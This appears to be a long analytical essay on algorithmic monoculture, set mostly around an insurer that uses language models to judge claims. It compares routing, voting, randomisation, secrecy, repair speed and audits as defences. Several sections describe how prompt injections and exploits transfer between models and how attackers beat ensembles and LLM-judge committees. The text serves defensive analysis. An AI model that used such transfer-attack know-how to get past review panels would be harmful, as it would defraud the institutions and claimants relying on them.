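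The paper's analysis of HELM could not determine whether the models shared flaws or the same questions were hard for all of them. It did find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models. The models there formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects they were good at.

The choice of baseline also affects a result about forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. At that correlation, averaging the three models is equivalent to using only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

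But Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so an unpredictable event gives them all a large error in the same direction. Suppose two people choose their forecasts at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, higher than the language models' 0.77. The models' correlation is still good reason to expect that averaging the three won't cancel much error. But it is weak evidence that they think alike, especially as the human range did not come from the same 568 questions.

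Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy the models' mistakes. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The sample was too small to rule out a modest influence from the models.

The right baseline depends on what an organisation wants to know. To estimate how bad its worst year could be, an insurer should count all the errors that occur together, including those on claims that anyone would get wrong. To find out whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes, it should set aside the claims that are hard for everybody. It could identify these by having experienced adjusters judge a sample, so that its measure of difficulty doesn't come from the models. Neither figure would measure how far an exploit transfers, because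 ordinary claims don't contain tricks designed to fool a model.

### Whether a shared model excludes more people

The best-known moral objection to monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) describe a hiring manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that this is arbitrary but does not, by itself, wrong the other applicants, because employers don't generally owe applicants a sensible decision. The rejected applicants can try another company, where the manager may use a different arbitrary criterion, such as whether they enjoy puns.

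If one algorithm with an arbitrary preference screens applicants for a whole sector, the people it misjudges lose a wide range of opportunities. Creel and Hellman argue that harm on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Standard fairness tests might miss it, since an algorithm can treat groups equally on average and still misjudge the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman therefore think the remedy should make decisions less uniform, even if each remains somewhat arbitrary.

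Hedden and Raghavan reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, as in Peng and Garg's hiring model, the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and we know nothing about how the firms' algorithms rank them. With a shared ranking, the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up, so a given candidate misses out only by coming last, a one-in-three chance. With separate rankings, there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely combinations, and the candidate misses out in 12 of them, which is also one in three.

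They give a similar answer to the worry that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole racial or social group. Even 90 separate algorithms can exclude a group, although they are unlikely all to rank it last, because people can miss out without coming last in any ranking. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second will get no job if each firm hires a different favourite. Which system is riskier depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each of them ranks some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group when there are too few jobs to reach it. If none of them does, only separate algorithms could exclude an entire group.

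This is a good reply about jobs, but many decisions don't allocate a fixed number of places. An insurer that wrongly refuses a valid claim doesn't pay another claimant instead. A lender with enough capital can approve everyone who meets its standard, so if all lenders adopt the same model and keep the same cutoff, more people may end up with no loan. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed cutoffs would leave more people out under monoculture, but object that in hiring this assumes there are more jobs under polyculture. Lenders and insurers, however, can approve more loans and claims under polyculture.

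The pymetrics data fall between these cases. The models used a fixed cutoff, so they could recommend any number of people, but the employers had a limited number of jobs. The 4 per cent who received no recommendation after ten applications probably lost the chance to have a person consider them. Unemployment didn't necessarily rise, since others presumably took the jobs. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that human consideration is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement or interview practice.

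Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm could leave the same people without one year after year. Long unemployment can damage people's health and finances and make employers less willing to hire them, so it matters how widely a society spreads it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose two firms each hire their first choice, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B gets no job, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B gets no job again. They add that any decent shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. The pymetrics system did not do so in the short term, because applicants had to wait 330 days to replace their game results, whatever they had learned in the meantime.

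## What running several different models does against exploits

An insurer that fears exploits could buy three models from different companies instead of one. It could send each claim to one of them at random (random routing), or have all three read every claim and pay if at least two approve, or only if all three do. Variety also arises unplanned when separate institutions each use their own model and applicants choose where to apply, as borrowers choose between lenders.

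### Reach with three models

Suppose an exploit always works on model A and works on models B and C independently, each with probability t, the transfer rate. Under random routing, a third of the claims go to A and the rest go to B or C. In a majority vote, the attacker has A's approval and needs one more, from either B or C. If approval must be unanimous, the attacker needs both B and C. An attacker who can choose the model goes to A.

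| Arrangement | Reach | t = 0.1 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | (1 + 2t) / 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote | 1 − (1 − t)² | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Unanimous approval | t² | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Applicant chooses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the insurer used only model A, the reach would be 1. At a transfer rate of 0.1, all three options reduce it a lot. At 0.6, a majority vote stops only 16 per cent of the attacker's claims and does worse than routing. Voting and routing do equally well at a transfer rate of 1/3.

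Random routing and free choice can involve exactly the same models, but they differ in who assigns the case. At t = 0.1, the reach is 0.40 under random routing and 1 under free choice. An insurer can accidentally lose the advantage of random routing by randomly assigning a claim again each time it is resubmitted. After three attempts, the claim has a 70 per cent chance of reaching A at least once. The insurer can prevent this by sending resubmitted claims back to the model that first read them.

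The figures for voting are averages over many exploits. If the models always respond to a trick in the same way, a given exploit gets past the panel on every claim or on none. At t = 0.1, 19 per cent of the exploits that work on A will also win a majority vote, so an attacker who can test them needs to find about five on average. At $100,000 per search, as in the earlier example, that costs about $526,000, slightly more than the $500,000 available from 1,000 claims. At t = 0.6, it costs only $119,000. If approval must be unanimous, the average cost is $10 million at t = 0.1 and $278,000 at t = 0.6.

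If several tricks fit in one document, an attacker may be able to find one for each of the three models and use them all at once, for $300,000 in total, rather than wait for a single exploit that transfers. Two are enough to win a majority vote. The tricks might interfere with one another or make the claim look strange, but if they don't, the cost of beating a panel grows only in proportion to the number of models.

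The formulas also assume that an exploit's success on B is unrelated to its success on C. Suppose that 10 per cent of A's exploits work on every model and the rest work only on A. The transfer rate and the reach under routing stay at 0.1 and 0.40, but the reach under unanimous approval rises to 0.10, ten times the figure in the table. Real attacks seem to include both kinds. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one group of nearly identical texts beat nine models. The organisers also released 95 attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model but worked on no closed model.

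### What unanimity costs honest applicants

Suppose each model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of valid claims, and the three make these mistakes independently. One model, or random routing among the three, would refuse 100 of 1,000 valid claims. A majority vote would refuse 28, because at least two models would have to make the same mistake. If all three models had to approve a claim, one mistake would be enough to block it, and the insurer would refuse 271.

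Requiring unanimous approval refuses fewer valid claims if the models tend to refuse the same ones. If their mistaken refusals coincided completely, the rule would refuse only 100. But models whose mistakes overlap that much may also be vulnerable to the same exploits, in which case the rule would give the insurer little protection.

An insurer could relax the rule by having an adjuster decide whenever the models disagree. If the models' mistakes were independent, adjusters would read 270 of the 1,000 valid claims. They would also read nearly all the claims that used A's exploit at t = 0.1, but only 64 per cent of them at t = 0.6, because all three models would approve the rest. Adjusters would still have to recognise the exploit in the claims they read.

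### When applicants can choose

An honest applicant is least likely to be refused everywhere when institutions decide separately. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good borrowers, and their errors are independent, all three will refuse only one good borrower in 1,000.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* defends this kind of variety using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points through which people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and strictly controls who gets through. The paper adapts a thought experiment about a society in which warrior is the only valued role and a competition at age 16 decides who becomes one. Any flaw in that test has a large effect, because a talented fighter whose skills it doesn't measure has no other way in. The paper therefore recommends several ways of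 assessing people as well as several kinds of opportunity.

In the same thought experiment, warriors' children receive special coaching, which may raise their test scores more than it improves their fighting. A second test would help the overlooked fighter, but candidates who could choose would pick the test they had been coached for, as with the college entrance exams.

Letting borrowers choose their lender also changes who bears the losses. Suppose 30 dishonest borrowers have an exploit for lender A, with a transfer rate of 0.1 to lenders B and C. If they were split equally at random, ten would go to each lender and about 12 would succeed, ten of them at A. If they can choose, all 30 go to A and succeed. Lender A then has a strong reason to fix its model, while B and C may not know about the problem.

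### What software engineers learned

Computer security researchers debated monoculture long before institutions used language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) warned that a single virus or worm could disable a large share of the world's computers at once, because most ran Microsoft's operating systems. They urged governments to encourage a wider range of systems.

Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that running different software helps against only some attacks. It helps against those that exploit programming errors, because another program probably has different errors. But many attacks exploit careless configuration, and an organisation with only one system can learn to configure it properly and repeat that everywhere. Others exploit misplaced trust between computers, which changing software does little to prevent.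 Birman and Schneider favoured keeping a monoculture and using automatic tools to vary each copy slightly, so that an attack built for one copy would fail on others.

If none of the insurer's three models checks an invoice with the builder who supposedly issued it, a good forgery will get past all of them, however different their designs. Phoning the builder to confirm the invoice would protect the insurer from forgeries better than buying a fourth model.

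Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple missile defence program from the same specification, and each version was run on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently.

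Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). As with the language models' test questions, some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with a probability of θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

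chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that two fail together would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard input but never fails on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

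An attacker makes this worse by submitting only hard inputs. In the example, both programs fail on 1 per cent of the hard inputs, which is 10,000 times the rate predicted by independence. Tests on ordinary cases are therefore a poor guide to how a panel would perform under attack, even if they correctly measure the correlation between ordinary errors.

*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own θ for each input, and the covariance between the two methods' θ values replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

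This suggests that an insurer should look for different methods before different suppliers. It could combine a language model that reads the claim with a simple formula that compares the amount with local repair prices. A prompt injection can't work on the formula, which takes only numbers. A forged invoice with a plausible price could still get past both.

### Attackers who know about the ensemble

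Image recognition researchers tried for years to combine several models into ensembles that would resist deliberate attacks. The attacks were small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, that made a model misidentify it. Ensembles seemed a promising defence because a change designed for one model may fail on another.

Running several different models has worked badly against attackers who knew about the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested combinations of defences, including some designed to work together, and still found small changes to the input that fooled them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each, including an ensemble of models trained to give different predictions.

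An attacker with full access to an ensemble can calculate how each change to a picture affects the combined verdict and adjust the picture until the verdict changes. The ensemble is then just a larger model that takes more computing power to attack. Attackers can also benefit from using several models. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) that pictures designed to fool several models at once were more likely to fool a model the attacker had never used.

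These results are old, and attackers usually can't inspect the internals of today's commercial language models. An insurer's panel would also be harder to study if claimants saw only the panel's final decision. But an attacker who knew which models were on the panel could still test claims privately on each.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested prompt injections on five language models used as judges. The attacks transferred between models at rates of 50.5 to 62.6 per cent, and they recommended committees of several models as a defence. If an exploit that works on one of three models transfers to each of the others independently at those rates, it would pass a majority vote 76 to 86 per cent of the time and a unanimous vote 26 to 39 per cent of the time. A committee of this size would need a stricter rule than a majority to give much protection.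 These figures are calculated from average transfer rates, and an attacker who tuned a text against the whole committee could do better. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones.

Attacks transfer unevenly between newer models. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust model often beat weaker ones too, so an insurer that uses the most robust model may gain little by also requiring approval from weaker ones.

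### Training models to fail on different cases

An institution that builds its own models can try to make their errors differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines how far this is possible when all the models must learn from the same data. It measures the chance that every model is wrong about the same person, while requiring each model to be accurate on its own.

The simplest method is to train each model on a separate, independent sample. If one model trained this way has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that three models all misjudge that applicant is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But if each model needs as much data as before, three models need three times as much.

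A cheaper method may exist, depending on where the errors come from. Many training procedures involve chance, for example in a model's starting values. If an error comes mainly from these random choices, the developer can retrain on the same data with new ones and may get a model that judges the applicant correctly. Retraining on the same data won't help if the error comes from the data.

The paper illustrates the second problem with a rare group of qualified people. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members, and every model trained on that sample may then reject all of the group's members. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no procedure can avoid this need for more data.

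The paper finds that a property called replicability helps when the data are adequate. A training procedure is replicable if the same random choices usually produce exactly the same model from different samples of the same population. The model then depends mostly on the random choices and very little on the particular sample, so making new random choices has nearly the same effect as collecting new data. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the chance of every model failing on the same case falls exponentially as the developer trains more of them.

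These guarantees cover accidental errors on a case chosen before training. An attacker, however, can study the finished models and look for cases on which all of them fail. Such cases may exist even if the models are very unlikely to all fail on any given ordinary applicant. The method could still reduce the number of people whom every model wrongly rejects, which is the harm the paper addresses.

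### Assigning different models to different users

A central adviser can also give different models to different people. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, studied this for cereal farms in Morocco. A model that recommends too much nitrogen on one farm does limited harm, but if every farm uses it, the excess adds up across the region. If farms use different models, some of the errors may offset one another in the regional total, though no single farm's recommendation becomes more accurate.

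Belgaid compared nine types of model on five crop systems, then calculated how to divide farms among the best three for each crop. The calculation added each farm's own error to a penalty for the combined error of all farms, and allowed average accuracy to worsen by at most 10 per cent. This division reduced the total modelled loss by 11 to 42 per cent, and by 19 per cent on average.

The best division was often close to using one model for every farm. For irrigated wheat, it gave 92 per cent of farms the most accurate model, because the second-best model's error was more than twice as large. For silage maize, where the second-best model's error was only about 17 per cent larger, the share was 57 per cent. Splitting the farms equally among three models would have increased the average error by 23 to 99 per cent, depending on the crop, far above the limit.

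The gains also depended on the models making different mistakes. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the models' shared errors, the reductions fell to between 1 and 16 per cent, and at 0.95 or above they almost disappeared. Belgaid also assumed the size of the regional penalty and the share of each model's error that affects all farms together. The models had learned to reproduce an existing system's recommendations, so the study doesn't show what would happen to harvests or pollution. It is more useful for showing that an organisation has to measure both the accuracy it would give up and the correlation between errors before choosing a mixture.

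*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a mixture of real language models in a simulated freight market. On each of 30 days, 50 AI agents booked trucks from 20 carriers. In the usual version, every agent ran on a GPT model. Another version divided the agents almost equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Mixing models from three companies made little difference to concentration, which Ezaki and colleagues measured as the share of recent first choices that went to the three most popular carriers. It averaged 0.46 with GPT alone and 0.41 with the mixture, a difference that could have been due to chance, since they ran the mixture only five times. The mixture had little effect because all three companies' models had the same favourite carrier on the first day. In one market, it was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability,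 so the agreement may have reflected good judgment. But a carrier that dishonestly made itself look cheap and reliable could have attracted agents using all three companies' models at once.

Choosing a different model may have helped more than mixing models. With Anthropic's model alone, concentration stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 however many carriers the agents could choose from, though Ezaki and colleagues did not directly compare this with the mixture. When they showed GPT agents how much capacity each carrier had left that day, concentration fell to 0.29 and the shippers' average gain more than doubled, because agents could avoid carriers that were already full. These agents all used the same model, but they made more varied choices because they had different information.

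### Suppliers hidden behind other suppliers

An organisation can also pay for several models and get only one, because claims products with different names may send their documents to the same underlying model. If products A and B share a model and C uses a different one, an exploit for the shared model always wins a majority vote. If the exploit transfers to C at a rate of 0.1, its reach is 0.70 instead of 0.40 under random routing, and 0.10 instead of 0.01 under unanimous approval.

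Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined such hidden connections in their report *The AI Resilience Challenge* (November 2026). The university warns in its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), that failures could spread through several businesses and entire industries. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. They distinguished concentration risk, in which organisations depend on the same supplier, from correlation risk, in which separate systems make similar mistakes because they rely on similar data or assumptions.

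Concentration and correlation need different remedies. A company can discover concentration by asking each supplier which models and cloud services it uses, but it can discover correlation only by testing the systems on the same cases, including some designed to trick them. Insurers are exposed both through their own use of AI and through the companies they insure that use it. If one weakness affects many policyholders, their claims may arrive together even if the businesses have nothing else in common.

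The interviews identify ways this could happen, but the report did not measure how often it does or how much harm it causes. The European Central Bank raised a similar concern the same month, finding that the same technology could expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

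### The price of variety

Adding models can make an insurer more exposed to exploits if the new ones are weaker. In the competition, attackers beat the most robust model on 0.5 per cent of attempts and the least robust on 8.5 per cent. An insurer that split cases equally between these two would let through 4.5 per cent of attempts, nine times as many as if it used the stronger model alone. Using both would then protect only against an exploit that worked on the stronger model but not on the weaker one.

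Having three similarly priced models vote on each claim also costs about three times as much as using one model, while routing each claim to one of the three costs about the same as using one. Either way, the insurer has to audit all three, keep them up to date and repair their weaknesses. If its security team can test only one model thoroughly, three poorly tested models may be less safe than one well-tested model.

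Random routing also brings back some of the noise the insurer wanted to remove. Suppose the three models value the same $1,000 claim at $900, $1,000 and $1,100. The payments have a standard deviation of about $82, much less than the adjusters' $300, but two neighbours with identical damage could still receive payments $200 apart purely by chance. If all three models read every claim and the insurer pays the middle figure, both neighbours receive $1,000.

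## Randomness, secrecy and fast repair as other protections

Random routing needs several models, but an insurer can also add randomness to a single model's decisions. The insurer can instead hide how the model works, train it to resist manipulation, fix weaknesses quickly once someone finds them, or have people check some of its decisions.

### When randomness discourages gaming

Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification. An institution announces a rule, and people then decide whether a better result is worth the effort or expense of changing what the institution sees about them.

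The usual defence is to raise the pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people with scores of 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A pass mark of 52 keeps out someone with 49, because gaining three points would cost as much as acceptance is worth. The drawback, as mentioned earlier, is that qualified people with 50 or 51 also have to raise their scores.

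Sometimes the institution can't make its standard any stricter. In another of their examples, adapted here to insurance, half the claims are valid and come with a receipt, and the other half are invalid and don't. Forging a receipt costs half of what a successful claim pays. If the insurer pays only claims with receipts, everyone else forges one, so it pays every claim and is right half the time. Paying or refusing everything does no better. If it instead pays all claims with receipts and a randomly chosen half of the rest, forging a receipt raises the chance of payment from 50 to 100 per cent. That increase is worth no more than the forgery costs, so nobody has a reason to forge. The insurer is then right about all the valid claims and half the invalid ones, or 75 per cent overall.

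The improvement depends on the cost of forgery. If a forged receipt costs a fraction c of the payment, the insurer has to pay 1 − c of the claims without receipts to remove the incentive to forge, and it is right (1 + c)/2 of the time, or only 55 per cent at c = 0.1. This kind of randomness gives no protection against a hidden instruction that costs nothing to copy.

Randomizing also requires discipline. Once nobody forges receipts, receipts perfectly identify the valid claims, and the insurer could refuse every claim without one and be right every time, until claimants noticed. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule creates a temptation to abandon it. An institution that shares a market with many others has even less reason to keep randomizing, since its own restraint does little to discourage gaming. The law may also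 require identical decisions for identical applicants, which a random rule cannot guarantee.

Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the information noisier instead, for example by restricting what the institution may see. An institution may find it easier to work without information than to ignore information it has. Braverman and Garg also construct cases in which a fixed rule using noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule using exact scores.

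### Lotteries for close cases

Some philosophers defend random decisions as fairer. Hedden and Raghavan describe a manuscript in which Kathleen Creel proposes that individual firms randomise their screening of job applicants. Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system that excludes them if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) develops the idea using the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. On this theory, a person has a claim to a good when fairness is a reason to give it to them. If two patients need one kidney and one has a slightly stronger claim, the other should have a slightly smaller chance of getting it, instead of no chance. A weighted lottery does this by making each person's chance proportional to the strength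 of their claim.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could be very unfair if someone with a weak claim beat someone with a far stronger one. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose chances of survival are 99 and 1 per cent. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, which does not randomize the clearest cases. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, the top 125 receive places outright, and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125.

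They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63 per cent of those chosen were in this group. The partial lottery reduced that share by only 0.8 percentage points.

A second method did better by using chance where the predictions were least stable. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different random samples of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 received a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many versions had selected them. For one type of model, this put 32 per cent of the places into a lottery with a loss of 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large lottery around the cutoff. In simulations with at least three institutions, a partial lottery that lowered expected quality by 2 per cent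 reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 per cent.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants differ in merit, so fairness may require giving the job to the best one. They point out that Broome finds the weighted lottery plausible but gives no argument for it. And even if two candidates ideally deserved chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the stronger one would come closer to this than tossing a coin would. This is a strong objection to lotteries among people of clearly different merit, but it has less force near the cutoff, where the institution often can't tell who is better.

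Lotteries are also the wrong method for some decisions. Jain and colleagues reject them for criminal justice, because courts must judge each defendant without comparing them to others. The same reasoning applies to insurance, since an insurer owes payment on every valid claim.

Where lotteries are suitable, they reduce the reward for small manipulations, because a slightly higher score only slightly improves the chance of selection. But an exploit that produces a top score bypasses the lottery.

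### Chosen randomness and human noise

Jain and colleagues argue that human judges' existing inconsistency can't replace a deliberate lottery, because nothing ensures that it gives people chances in line with their claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. An institution that runs a lottery can choose which cases to include, publish the odds and check that they were followed. Noise among adjusters affects clear cases as well as close ones, and the insurer doesn't know how large it is without an audit.

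An insurer could also add noise on purpose to hide weaknesses from attackers, but this would make payments much less accurate. In the earlier example, an attacker needed only about 4 claims in each group to detect a trick worth $60 against a model whose valuations had a standard deviation of $30. Adding a random amount with a standard deviation of $60 to every payment would raise the number of claims needed to about 20 in each group. It would also increase the mean squared error from noise fivefold, from 900 to 4,500, and most of that error would fall on honest claimants.

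### What secrecy gains

People find it harder to game a rule they can't see. The best measurement of how much harder comes from a field experiment in Nairobi, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded their phone use, such as how many calls and texts they made. It imitated the apps of Kenyan lenders, which use similar data to decide who gets a loan.

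In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted from a week of phone use that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Some participants knew only this, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings. One example formula in the paper's 2026 online appendix paid 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, and minus another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening.

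When the rule was secret, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when people could see it. Disclosing a standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent, measured by how far payments were from what people's real characteristics warranted.

But each secret challenge lasted only a week, and little money was at stake. Someone with more time and more to gain can learn a rule by studying its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's loan approvals for several months. After working out the algorithm, the fraudster took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

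An attacker can uncover some secrets in very few attempts. Suppose an insurer automatically pays claims up to a secret limit between $0 and $10,240, and claimants can tell when a person has looked at their file. A claim for $5,120 reveals which half of the range contains the limit, and each further claim can halve the range again. After ten claims, the attacker knows the limit to within $10.

Secrecy also harms honest people, who can't find out why they were refused or what to correct. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, so institutions can't always keep their rules entirely secret.

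### Training a rule to expect manipulation

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a rule designed to work even after people had learned to game it. To build it, they measured how easily people could change each kind of behaviour. They recorded phone use in weeks without incentives, and in other weeks they paid people randomly chosen amounts for particular behaviours, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The same reward changed the number of texts people sent by 49 times as much as it changed the number of people they called during working hours.

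Their model assumes that each additional change costs more effort than the last, so people stop when the next one would cost more than it pays. This gives

behaviour under the rule = normal behaviour + reward per action / cost parameter

With a reward of 2 cents per call and a cost parameter of 0.5, a person makes four extra calls. Manipulation makes the data less informative about whom to reward because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. If everyone made four extra calls, the rule could subtract four from each person's total, as the insurer could subtract a constant $100 error.

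A standard rule uses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour, while the refitted rule uses the weights expected to work best once people have responded to them. In the rule for guessing income, refitting cut the penalty for each text sent from about 0.40 to 0.11 cents and stopped counting texts received. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to change.

The table shows the typical error in payments, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

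| | Standard rule | Refitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Once people knew the rule, refitting reduced the error by 11 per cent. The refitted rule, when disclosed, was still 9.3 per cent less accurate than the standard rule when kept secret. Refitting therefore recovered 59 per cent of the accuracy lost through disclosure, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance. Refitting also made the rule about 2 per cent less accurate when nobody had a reason to game it.

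The method protects only against manipulations that its designers have thought of. Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, which an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), compares to hiring friendly hackers to look for security weaknesses. An insurer could similarly measure how much it costs people to obtain a false invoice or a doctored photograph, and give less weight to whichever is cheaper, but it would still be unprepared for tricks its staff hadn't thought of.

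### How quickly one model can be repaired

When an insurer discovers a weakness in its model, it can correct every future decision at once. Correcting the same weakness in a large staff means retraining each adjuster, and some will forget or ignore the advice. An exploit that many people use is also easier to notice when one model handles every case, as Pearson found with memorised exam answers.

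The damage from an exploit before its repair is roughly

loss = cases per day × share exploited × value per case × days until repair

In this invented example, a large insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. An exploit against its model spreads quickly, but the insurer fixes it in four days. The alternative is a staff of adjusters with a minor weakness that few claimants know about and that lasts five years.

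| | Model | Adjusters |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share exploited | 5% | 0.1% |
| Value per exploited claim | $500 | $500 |
| Days until repair | 4 | 1,825 |
| Loss | $100,000 | $912,500 |

The exploit against the model costs 50 times as much per day ($25,000 compared with $500) but a ninth as much in total. The model would lose this advantage if the repair took more than 36 days.

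The model would also lose its advantage if attackers kept finding new exploits. Because it loses 50 times as much on days when someone exploits it, it does better than the adjusters only if there are fewer than about seven such days a year (2 per cent). Two four-day exploits a year would be too many. Fast repair is not enough if each repair leaves a similar weakness open, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

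The calculation assumes that the share of exploited claims stays constant, but a new exploit may spread. If one claimant uses it on the first day and the number doubles daily, the insurer loses $7,500 in four days and about $511,500 in ten. Half of the ten-day loss comes on the last day, so finding the exploit one day sooner would halve the loss.

The Kenyan lender's loss shows why repair can come too late. The fraudster spent months preparing, when there was little to notice, and then took all the money in a day. A limit on daily lending or a delay before payment would have helped more than a quick repair. Repair is also slow when an institution takes a long time to learn of its mistakes. A bank may wait months to see which borrowers default, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* notes that a social media company might take years to discover that foreign actors had gamed its ranking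 of posts.

Routine retraining on recent data can also fail, because it responds to the last manipulation and not the next. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule that relied heavily on an easily manipulated behaviour. After people exploited it, retraining moved the weight to other behaviours, people manipulated those, and the next retraining moved the weight back. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each version fitted its training data well, but its average squared error rose above 1,000 once people responded to it. A rule designed to account for manipulation had an error of about 7. They chose the numbers to show how badly retraining can perform. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did nearly as well as the refitted rule after about four rounds, but then became less accurate.

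### Random human audits

An insurer has to find an exploit before it can repair it, and one way to find it is to have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If a share s of claims contains the exploit, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − s)^n. For an exploit in 1 per cent of claims, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

This assumes that the auditor recognises the exploit. Some forgeries would fool most people, like the invoice in the earlier example that got past 80 per cent of adjusters. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the exploit at least once.

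| Share of claims with the exploit | Auditor always recognises it | Auditor recognises it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

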